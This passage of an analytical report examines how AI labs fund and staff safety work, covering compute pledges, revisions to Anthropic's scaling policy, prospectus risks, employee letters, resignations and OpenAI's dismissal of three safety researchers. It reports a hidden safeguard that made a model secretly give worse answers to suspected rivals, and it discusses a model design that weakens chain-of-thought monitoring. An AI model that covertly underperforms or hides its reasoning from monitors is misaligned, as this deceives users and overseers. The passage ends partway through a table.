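Outsiders can estimate safety staffing without a lab's help. In March 2026 a Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI how many people they employed on safety. The labs declined to answer, so the columnist turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. It found 373 people working on safety, a little over 3 percent of the four labs' combined staff of more than 11,000. Anthropic employed 119 of them.

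Glass.ai defined safety work broadly, counting people who keep AI tools secure or stop chatbots from worsening users' mental health, as well as those who work on alignment. It also included safety fellows on temporary contracts and people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff" who might work on safety. These choices could make the count too high, but a search of public profiles also misses people who say little about their work online.

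OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said Glass.ai's estimates were too low, but none gave an alternative. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams, "not siloed into one function", and that the figure of 119 "materially understates" its safety staff. xAI did not reply. Anthropic's objection is reasonable, because an engineer who spends half the week protecting model weights may not have a safety title, but a company could include that time in its own estimate. Even if the true number were twice Glass.ai's, safety staff would make up less than 7 percent of employees at the four labs.

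The staff count and the compute estimate are not directly comparable, because the 11,000 employees include salespeople and lawyers, while the 6 percent covers only research. Headcount is also a poor guide to results. The columnist notes that a core team of about a dozen people, out of some 4,000 at DeepMind, did most of the work on protein folding that led to a Nobel Prize. The columnist uses the example to argue that labs win public praise for projects they barely staff, but it also shows how much a small team can do.

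Headcount matters more for bargaining. Shlegeris's ten people on the inside could ask for very little, but the hypothetical leader in the earlier example delayed training to keep thirty cautious researchers. Anthropic's 119 is large enough to include such a group, but job titles can't show how many of them would leave over a training schedule.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. According to Gan, the company promised the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. The promise is often described more broadly, as 20 percent of the company's computing power.

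The difference is large for a growing company. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and doubled its supply every year. A team that had 20 units each year would have 20 percent of the company's compute in the first year and 2.5 percent in the fourth, when OpenAI would have 800 units. If the 20 units were instead a total divided evenly over the four years, the team would get 5 units a year, less than 1 percent of the company's compute in the fourth year.

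OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team within a year, and Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led it, left. Leike wrote in May 2024 that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that its compute never came close to the 20 percent OpenAI had pledged and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Fortune's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI has published no record of what the team received, so nobody outside can calculate the shortfall. The three years OpenAI still had to deliver the rest are a weak defence, because it had already closed the team that was supposed to use the compute.

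OpenAI's pledge illustrates March's idea that leaders hold an organisation together with promises about policy. It gave alignment researchers a reason to join or stay, and it required little of the company at first. Only the team and the people allocating chips could tell whether OpenAI was keeping its word. The team's main way to penalise a broken promise was to leave, but those who left could no longer check what happened to the compute.

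### How Anthropic's pause commitment changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case of a lab revising a safety promise. The first version, published in September 2023, required stronger safeguards for more capable models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* (2026), by the Substack writer itbb, compares it with later versions. Version 2.0, from October 2024, replaced some numerical thresholds with descriptions that are harder to check. In response, SaferAI, which grades labs' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 ("moderate") to 1.9 ("weak"). It cut the score again a year later, to 1.7.

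Anthropic made the largest change on 24 February 2026, when it adopted version 3.0.

| | First version, 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | The system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" | Anthropic will delay only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| If rivals don't take similar measures | Anthropic may revise its commitments | Some safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry |
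| Plans for new safeguards | Anthropic must have them before scaling further | Goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic calls nonbinding |

The first version of Anthropic's safety policy was weaker than many people remember. It only implied a pause, and it let Anthropic reconsider if other developers did not match its commitments. itbb reports a critic's claim that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", as Ulysses was bound to resist the sirens. Staff may therefore have trusted a stronger promise than the policy made.

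Version 3.0 still mentions delay. FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic Weakens Safety Commitments as Competitive Pressures Mount, While Cross-Industry Collaboration Advances* quotes the condition that Anthropic will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This closely resembles the 2013 race model, in which the leading team can take only as much care as its lead allows. The clause may seldom apply, since Amodei says American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. It also depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe about their lead, which outsiders would find almost impossible to disprove.

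#### Anthropic's reasons

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead". The company's policy adds that if one lab paused alone, the labs with the weakest protections would lead AI development. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, largely agreed. It pointed out that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard, and thought an honest policy was better than a commitment nobody expected the company to keep. But it also warned that many companies had modelled their own policies on Anthropic's and might copy the retreat.

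The race models only partly support Kaplan. In both the 2013 model and Gan's, a lab that slows down alone loses a lot, but it does reduce the danger.

#### The critics' reading

itbb argues that investors were behind the retreat. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it published the first version and $380 billion when it adopted version 3.0, and every revision came at a higher valuation. However, rivals' models were also improving throughout the period, so the dates fit Kaplan's explanation equally well. A better test would be a binding agreement among the labs to slow down. If Kaplan is right, Anthropic would restore its commitment once its rivals had made the same one. If investors are the obstacle, it would still resist.

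In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), thezvi writes that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Because Anthropic can change it at any time, he thinks its value depends on whether people trust the company. He still expects it to have some influence, partly because it gives the chief executive, the chief science officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust a chance to veto large advances in capability.

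Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, thinks Anthropic's safety policy was never adequate. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says the policy focused on future catastrophes and neglected the harm chatbots already do, and that Anthropic has now dropped a "veneer of safety". If she is right, the revision changed Anthropic's image more than its investment in safety.

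Investors did not visibly penalize Anthropic for dropping its pause commitment. The company raised $30 billion in the same month, and by late May its valuation had reached $965 billion. itbb concludes that the market rewards visible safety decisions, such as Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for domestic surveillance, and ignores promises about training. This is plausible, but Anthropic's revenue was growing so fast that a modest penalty from investors would have been hard to detect.

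#### What happened to the new goals

Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets nonbinding goals. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase of its most ambitious security research from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on broader security improvements. In October it judged that it had "broadly achieved" that phase, though it had put off work on the physical security of its prototype.

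Another Anthropic team completed a first-class system for attacking the company's own safeguards in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 target. The automated system matched or beat the best human attack in all 24 combinations of eight test questions and three generations of filters against biological weapons.

Anthropic also decided against a new target on data retention after an internal report. In October it retired a goal on keeping Claude's behaviour in line with its constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. It had met several parts of that goal but had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than intended.

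Anthropic chose the goals and decided whether it had met them, so the log can't prove that the company is investing enough. Still, the log is more informative than OpenAI's 20 percent pledge, which has no public record of progress. Anthropic says it hopes the public goals will push its departments to coordinate. Staff can judge Anthropic's progress better than outsiders can, because the company redacts the public version and gives the full one to all full-time employees, the board and the Trust.

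#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's closest rivals, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already made their policies depend on what other labs do. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that any such change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and to acknowledge the change publicly. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

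Anthropic was therefore not alone in making its safeguards conditional, and its original policy had a similar clause. If each of the three policies lets a lab lower its safeguards once a rival does, one careless release could free all three labs from their promises. A rule that let them lower their safeguards only after an independent body confirmed the rival's lapse would be harder to misuse.

### What Anthropic told investors

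Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026. The risk section takes up 93 of the 335 pages. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Length alone shows little, because companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks, according to the IPO specialist Jay Ritter, quoted by CBS News.

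The passages on reputation are more informative because they describe pressure from opposite directions:

- If Anthropic fails to manage the risks of its models, its brand and finances could suffer, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.
- People may also object to the positions it takes on political and social questions, or to its failure to take one.
- Newsbeast reports that statements by its executives have already drawn criticism from influential politicians, industry figures and regulators.

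Anthropic's S-1 also lists Amodei's reputation as a risk (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Because so much of Anthropic's public image depends on him, an attack on his sincerity could damage trust in the company's safety work even if the work had not changed.

Anthropic warned investors that safety work is costly but gave no figure for it in the draft prospectus that Hindustan Times describes. How the company manages compute may partly explain the omission. In a passage Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its chips "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among customers, its own staff and building models, and says demand has historically exceeded capacity. Unless Anthropic sets aside a fixed share for safety, its leaders can move chips from safety to a product launch, or the other way, without breaking any commitment to investors.

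The evidence of commercial pressure against delay is clearer. In the draft prospectus, Anthropic told investors that new models drive customer usage and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is "inherent to remaining at the ...". thezvi concludes from the final version that, apart from hosting embedded evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only with the rest of the industry, although Anthropic disclosed a delay to pretraining in the same prospectus. Anthropic has therefore warned prospective investors that safety may cost them money, but has not estimated how much.

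#### How much weight a risk factor deserves

According to the newsletter The State of AI, before the prospectus, talking about existential risk had few drawbacks for Anthropic and even helped its brand. In the United States, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a material false statement or omission without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

This liability mostly punishes companies for leaving risks out. Listing extra risks gives a company some protection against lawsuits, so its lawyers have reason to include remote ones. The warning that Anthropic could lose key staff does not show that leaders changed any decision to keep them. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged its accuracy or adequacy.

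The strongest evidence in a prospectus is a specific statement about what the company has done or spent, because a court could later compare it with internal records. The 6 percent estimate is the kind of statement that would benefit most from being in a prospectus, but Anthropic published it in a blog post.

### Who could catch a false statement

The penalties for a false statement differ widely between these records.

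| Record | Who could catch a false statement | What it might cost the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 6 percent | Staff who manage compute, and embedded evaluators | Staff trust and press criticism |
| OpenAI's 20 percent promise | The team that was to receive the compute | Resignations |
| Responsible Scaling Policy and roadmap | Staff, the board, the Trust and outside reviewers | Staff complaints, resignations and lower grades from groups such as SaferAI |
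| Frontier Compliance Framework | California's attorney general, with help from whistleblowers | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| Prospectus | Staff, banks and lawyers, and later the courts | Lawsuits from shareholders and action by regulators |

Anthropic published a second safety policy, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025 to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. The framework has more legal force than the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy but may commit Anthropic to less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complained that the framework has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. The fines are also small relative to Anthropic's revenue, which thezvi gives as $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million about every eight minutes.

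Concern for reputation can change a lab's conduct faster than the law can when outsiders have a written record to react to. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page document describing the model. According to itbb, the document mentioned a hidden safeguard that made the model secretly give worse answers to anyone who appeared to be using it to develop a rival frontier system. Researchers found the passage within hours, and one policy analyst called it "secret sabotage". About a day later Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, though it kept the restriction. Customers and researchers could bring about this change only because Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard. They could not have reacted in the same way to an undisclosed cut in a safety team's chips.

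Outside reviewers can see more if the lab cooperates. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions about its February 2026 Risk Report. METR tried to mark where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's internal tests of its models' research abilities. Readers still have to trust METR's account of that evidence, but METR has less reason than Anthropic to present it favorably.

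#### Auditing compute

Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic argues compute is among the easiest inputs to AI research to verify. Total compute is easier to verify than how it is used. An auditor can count chips and the hours they run, but must read code or question researchers to learn whether a job was meant to make a model safer or more capable.

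Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each lab record every job on its chips in a database, including who ran it, on which model and with what data. Someone would then classify the jobs, and the lab would publish the totals. They warn that a basic version would not work against labs that wanted to cheat. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent.

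Labs could also cheat by relabelling their work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest a definition that would be hard to game. They would count doubtful cases as capability research, because wrongly excluding work that speeds up AI does more damage than wrongly including work that doesn't. They note that the simplest rule would be to count everything a lab does as capability research, but a lab would then get no credit for using its chips on safety. Anthropic applies the same cautious principle to work that advances safety and capabilities equally.

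Dean and Larsen designed their audit to check a slowdown. In their example, capability research falls from 66 to 20 percent of a lab's compute, so an error of 6 percentage points would not hide the change. However, that error is as large as the share of research compute that Anthropic says it spends on safety. An audit this accurate could therefore show that a lab had sharply cut capability research, but not whether it had doubled its safety work or stopped it.

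## Staff letters, resignations and dismissals

Because auditors cannot yet check how labs use their chips, employees are usually the first to know when a lab neglects safety. Since 2024, staff at the leading labs have signed statements, resigned publicly and, in a few cases, lost their jobs after pressing their concerns. It is hard to tell whether any of this changed how much labs spend on safety, because staff tend to protest after incidents that also worry leaders, customers and governments.

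### OpenAI's departures in 2024

Between February and May 2024 OpenAI lost eight people known for their concern about AI safety, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. The most prominent were Sutskever and Leike, who led the Superalignment team. Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. OpenAI had fired two others, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Four of the eight appear not to have signed the November 2023 letter in which almost all of OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return. This fits Hirschman's worry that the people most willing to object are the first to leave.

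Kokotajlo gave up shares in OpenAI so that he could criticise it. Vox reported in May 2024 that departing employees had to promise never to disparage the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms soon afterwards and released former employees from them. Anthropic had put similar promises in some severance agreements and began removing them after the criticism of OpenAI. One of its co-founders conceded that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention the promise, but some former employees replied that theirs had plainly forbidden them to.

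Both labs probably dropped these terms because of press coverage, since they had kept them until outsiders found out. The labs gave up little, but the change matters for later protests, because staff who resign can inform outsiders only if they are free to talk.

The departures do not seem to have led to more compute for alignment research. OpenAI closed the Superalignment team and spread its work across other groups. Its board set up a Safety and Security Committee within two weeks of Leike's resignation, but OpenAI had also just begun training a new flagship model, which would have been reason enough to create one.

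### The Pacing the Frontier statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, the largest staff action so far. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and asked nothing of the labs themselves. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signatories and said that they did not want a pause, but wanted labs and governments to be able to slow down later if necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

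Signatures reached 1,293 within days, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*, and later rose to 1,386. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who signed, guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 percent of all employees at the leading labs. Her guess implies that those labs have about 14,000 to 17,000 employees, which is plausible given that Glass.ai counted just over 11,000 at four of them in March.

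*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, puts the number of signatures from OpenAI at 394, a little over a quarter of the total. No other company's figure is public. The twenty names that the organisers displayed first show which companies had senior people willing to sign, but not how many employees signed.

| Company | Names among the first twenty | Senior signatories |
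|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | Dario Amodei, chief executive; co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 4 | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer; Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment |
| OpenAI and its foundation | 4 | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| Meta | 3 | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research |
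| Thinking Machines | 1 | John Schulman, chief scientist |
| xAI | 0 | None |

#### Staff and leaders on the same list

A petition constrains leaders when employees use it to ask for something those leaders don't want to give. A chief executive and several chief scientists signed this one alongside their employees, and it was addressed to a government. Any resulting slowdown would apply to every lab, so a leader could support it without giving up any of their own lab's lead. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the statement. In a response quoted in Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

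Careful wording also made the statement easier to sign. thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one, used "pacing" instead of "pause", and did not spell out the worst dangers. People could therefore sign it while disagreeing about nearly everything else. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive. The number of signatures is therefore weak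 evidence of how many employees would support a delay to their own lab's next model.

The statement may have mattered more for what employees learned about each other. Schulman wrote that he signed to help create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows everyone else also sees the problem. The cautious researchers in the invented example gain influence by acting together, which they can do only if they know how many of them there are.

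No lab announced a delay or more compute for safety in response to the statement. OpenAI had already shut down and locked away the unreleased model involved in the intrusion, so the statement can't have prompted that decision. The lab leaders' views also predated the statement. Altman said in July that he had spoken with White House officials about the need to pace AI development, and Anthropic had argued in June that the world should have the option of slowing down.

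### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon acted alone and named the companies he blamed. He was a 27-year-old pretraining researcher whose job was to make models more powerful, not safer. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026, partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. In late August METR published its report on the Hugging Face intrusion, which Coxon later described as a moment of shock.

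On Tuesday 8 September Coxon announced his resignation on X, writing that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon called the labs' safety work inadequate under so much competitive pressure, not fake. Coxon also argued that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to go faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not make this decision alone. He told The Wall Street Journal that he had found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere. But he no longer believed that any company could build AGI responsibly without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown.

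Anthropic employees were soon discussing the resignation in their group chats. One wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public" and that this was a good thing, The Irish Times reports. Within a day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". At least one senior employee therefore felt able to criticise the company's position in public.

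On Wednesday Coxon said in an interview that his decision had been "mostly a gradual emotional thing" until something snapped. On Thursday Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, and two researchers who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind also published warnings. By then Coxon's posts had received more than 150 million views, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

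Altman met OpenAI's staff the same week and told them that the company might pace its development, perhaps together with several other labs, though he warned that some might refuse. OpenAI said that it had recently slowed parts of its model development and paused some internal training for safety reasons. On Saturday 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Altman and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, quickly agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported it. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access.

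#### How much one resignation changed

Two chief executives promised more outside scrutiny within four days of Coxon's announcement. The timing suggests that the resignation influenced them, but both were also under other pressures. METR had just shown how serious the intrusion was, members of Congress were demanding investigations, and employees had been urging caution since July. Anthropic's June proposal also contained much of the case for slowing down. Coxon's resignation probably explains why leaders spoke that week, and to such a large audience, better than it explains their beliefs.

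His influence also came from the public rather than from the loss of his work. Replacing one pretraining researcher would cost a large lab very little, and Coxon himself said that his resignation would not slow the race. In the earlier example of a leader choosing how long to delay, a public resignation adds to the public's penalty for going ahead, and can do so even if nobody else leaves.

No lab announced a new delay to training that week. The obstacles to a delay were the same as before. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, Chinese companies had competitive models, and executives feared that an agreement to slow down together would break antitrust law, according to two people who spoke to the New York Times. Anthropic's six-week delay came more than two months later, so many other things could have caused it.

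#### The charge of staged publicity

Coxon expected people to suspect a publicity stunt, and wrote in his thread that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". He said that executives and senior researchers who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private. People mainly suspected the executives who responded to him. Two days after Amodei's essay, the digital rights group Fight for the Future published a statement on Common Dreams titled *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Other critics called the essay a ploy to raise interest in Anthropic's shares.

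Coxon's resignation was probably not staged. He accused his employer of irresponsibility shortly before it sold shares, and he left the industry instead of joining a competitor. His colleagues' private messages also matched what he said in public. Anthropic may still have gained from the attention, since its chief executive could present himself as the leader who listened, but that would not show that the company arranged the resignation.

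### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees who stay and argue risk dismissal. On 1 October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the July statement popularized.

The three had been trying to limit how OpenAI designs its models. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model intends to misbehave. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, because it passes information through some of its layers twice before producing each piece of text. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that this makes a model more capable and cheaper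 to run but probably harder to monitor. OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation a substantial decrease in how well staff could monitor Astra. Pachocki replied to critics that the depth of Astra's computation was still within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and said he too was worried about a race towards models nobody could monitor.

By August, Balesni and some colleagues had drafted a proposal for labs to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Agreeing would be a large sacrifice for safety, since a lab would give up a technique that improves its models. Shlegeris expects a small safety team to be refused requests of this kind.

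On 1 September the technology news site The Information published an article about Astra's new design, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on the app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company. It reports that a week later OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings held at the same time.

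| | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Why they lost their jobs | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | OpenAI used a pretext to punish them for their safety work |
| Contact with outsiders | They used Signal, which it had not approved, though this was not the only reason | Talking to outside safety groups was part of their job, and they shared no secrets |
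| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself was not the problem | She opened a sensitive email by mistake, reported it within minutes and had already asked IT to remove the access |
| The leak to The Information | It investigated the three as possible sources | They were not the source |
| Details | It keeps employment matters private | They received no written explanation |

In a note reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three fired researchers had described. They also denied that OpenAI had ever fired anyone for raising concerns. The three answered that they had followed the rules in force at the time. According to Korbak and colleagues, OpenAI was still working out its policies for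 such an investigation while they were carrying it out.

#### Why outsiders cannot settle it

Without the details, neither account can be ruled out. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi accepts that OpenAI may have good legal and ethical reasons for not publishing what it found about former employees. But Understanding AI notes that a company that had fired people in retaliation would also have strong reasons to deny it. OpenAI's denial is therefore weak evidence, because it would probably have denied retaliation either way.

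OpenAI's past makes many people more inclined to believe the researchers. The company fired Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak, but he says he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also says he had taken security concerns to the board. However, Balesni himself wrote that part of him hoped the cause was only a badly run investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer, as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. If so, OpenAI's leaders may not have meant to silence anyone, though the people who stayed could have become just as cautious.

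#### The effect on open disagreement

Before his dismissal, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Other OpenAI staff also spoke freely, including Julie Steele, a safety researcher who said publicly in September that AI companies needed to slow down.

Afterwards Korbak reported that former colleagues had told him they were afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. thezvi found that former employees criticised the firings while current employees made no comment. Both observations suggest that the firings discouraged staff from speaking, but they are weak evidence. Korbak is a party to the dispute, and employees might have stayed silent because they knew something that justified the decision or because lawyers had told them to. OpenAI said that spirited and highly critical debates about safety still happened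 there every day.

OpenAI could collect better evidence by counting, for the months before and after 1 October, how many concerns staff raised internally and how many employees agreed to speak to outside evaluators. A fall in both would support the researchers, especially if other labs did not see the same fall. The number of employees who speak to evaluators also matters for safety investment, because evaluators learn much of what they know from staff. Wang said she feared that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was going on.

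thezvi suggests that words can't repair the damage, since OpenAI would endorse openness whether or not it meant to allow it. The company would need to do something that a lab hostile to dissent would not do. Clear written rules on how staff may work with outside groups, which the researchers asked for, would be a start. They would let an employee check in advance whether a conversation was safe.

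#### What followed

The three researchers had asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and protect open discussion with outside researchers. OpenAI told staff it strongly agreed, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Some weeks later it announced that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, assessed its safety systems from inside. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

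Altman had promised more access before the dismissals, so the pilot is better evidence that OpenAI kept an existing promise than that the letter won a new one. The letter may still have made it harder to break that promise while reporters were watching. OpenAI did not say it would stop using Astra's design. It described protecting monitoring as a commitment for the whole industry, which leaves each lab free to wait for the others.

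Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced at about the same time, lets its staff share information with METR, but not details of model architectures. The designs that most worried the three researchers are therefore among the things an evaluator is least likely to see. Whatever OpenAI's reasons for firing the researchers, it then had three fewer people working on safety.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

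Staff at the other labs have done less in public. Google DeepMind employees joined the staff meetings that followed the Hugging Face intrusion, and several of its leaders, including co-founder Shane Legg, signed the July statement. Three days after Coxon resigned, Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would "kill us all". Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Google responded publicly to the July statement only by saying it was committed to developing AI safely. None of this led to a visible change in its safety investment.

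Google's staff won a larger concession in 2018, when thousands of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google then decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out work on weapons. Employees had asked for one specific thing that their leaders could do alone, and giving up a single contract did not slow the company's research. But Google dropped the pledge on weapons in 2025.

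At Meta, Zhao, Song and Summer Yue, the company's director of alignment and risk, signed the July statement, and researchers discussed Coxon's posts with as much interest as staff elsewhere. Meta's staff do not seem to have protested publicly against their own leaders, and neither do xAI's, though Musk quickly endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. Employees at these two companies may worry less about safety or expect less from complaining, or those who would have protested may have already left. Besley and Ghatak's model suggests that a lab known for speed would attract people who object less, but we can't tell from the lack of protest which explanation is right.

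### What recruits can change

Job candidates can also influence labs. Amodei argues that rivals copy a responsible practice once candidates tell them that the practice was why they chose Anthropic. This would be a gentler trust constraint than a resignation, and it could affect several labs at once. But his evidence comes only from people who accepted Anthropic's offers.

As an invented example, suppose 100 researchers have offers from both Anthropic and a rival. Twenty care about a safety practice that only Anthropic follows and all choose Anthropic, while the other 80 split evenly. Anthropic gets 60 people, and 20 of them would honestly cite the practice as a reason for joining. If the rival copied the practice, those 20 would split evenly too, and the rival would gain 10 people. But suppose another 20 of Anthropic's recruits cite the practice because they want to fit in, as thezvi suspects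 some do. The rival would then think that 40 people cared about the practice and expect to gain 20 by copying it. It might adopt the practice even if it wasn't worth adopting for recruitment alone, which would be good for safety until the rival noticed its mistake.

The best-known recent case of one lab copying another does not fit the argument well. OpenAI promised evaluators more access on the same day Amodei's essay appeared, far too soon for job candidates to have had any effect. Public attention explains the timing better. Bad publicity also led the labs to change their non-disparagement policies, and in that case Anthropic followed OpenAI.

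thezvi objects that Anthropic has to stay at the frontier to attract these people, which pushes other labs to go faster as well as to behave better. He adds that a lab could set the same example from second place. If he is right, the recruitment argument supports using safety to recruit staff, but not having them build the most powerful model.

#### Who stays and who moves

Retention figures collected by outsiders are less open to this bias. In 2025 SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers through public data, estimated that 80 percent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way.

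These numbers are consistent with Amodei's argument, but money could explain them equally well. Anthropic's valuation rose so steeply after 2023 that employees who left early gave up a lot of money. Google DeepMind's rate was almost as high as Anthropic's without the same emphasis on safety in recruitment. The figures also cover all staff and predate the events of 2026. A more direct test would compare departures among safety researchers and other staff before and after February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. If safety researchers had stayed because of that commitment, more of them should have left afterwards, even though the value of everybody's shares kept rising.

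Safety researchers have moved in both directions between OpenAI and Anthropic. Leike left OpenAI in 2024 and now works at Anthropic, while Korbak worked at Anthropic before he joined OpenAI. When a safety researcher changes labs, the industry's total safety staff stays the same, but the old lab's leaders have one fewer employee likely to object to the next training run.

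## Slowdowns that labs have made and how outsiders responded

Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed some of their work in 2026. Anthropic did so months before any staff protested in public. Each lab acted alone, decided for itself when to resume, and kept many other projects going. The table lists the slowdowns roughly in the order they began.

| What the lab held back | Trigger | Length | What continued | Cost |
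|---|---|---|---|---|
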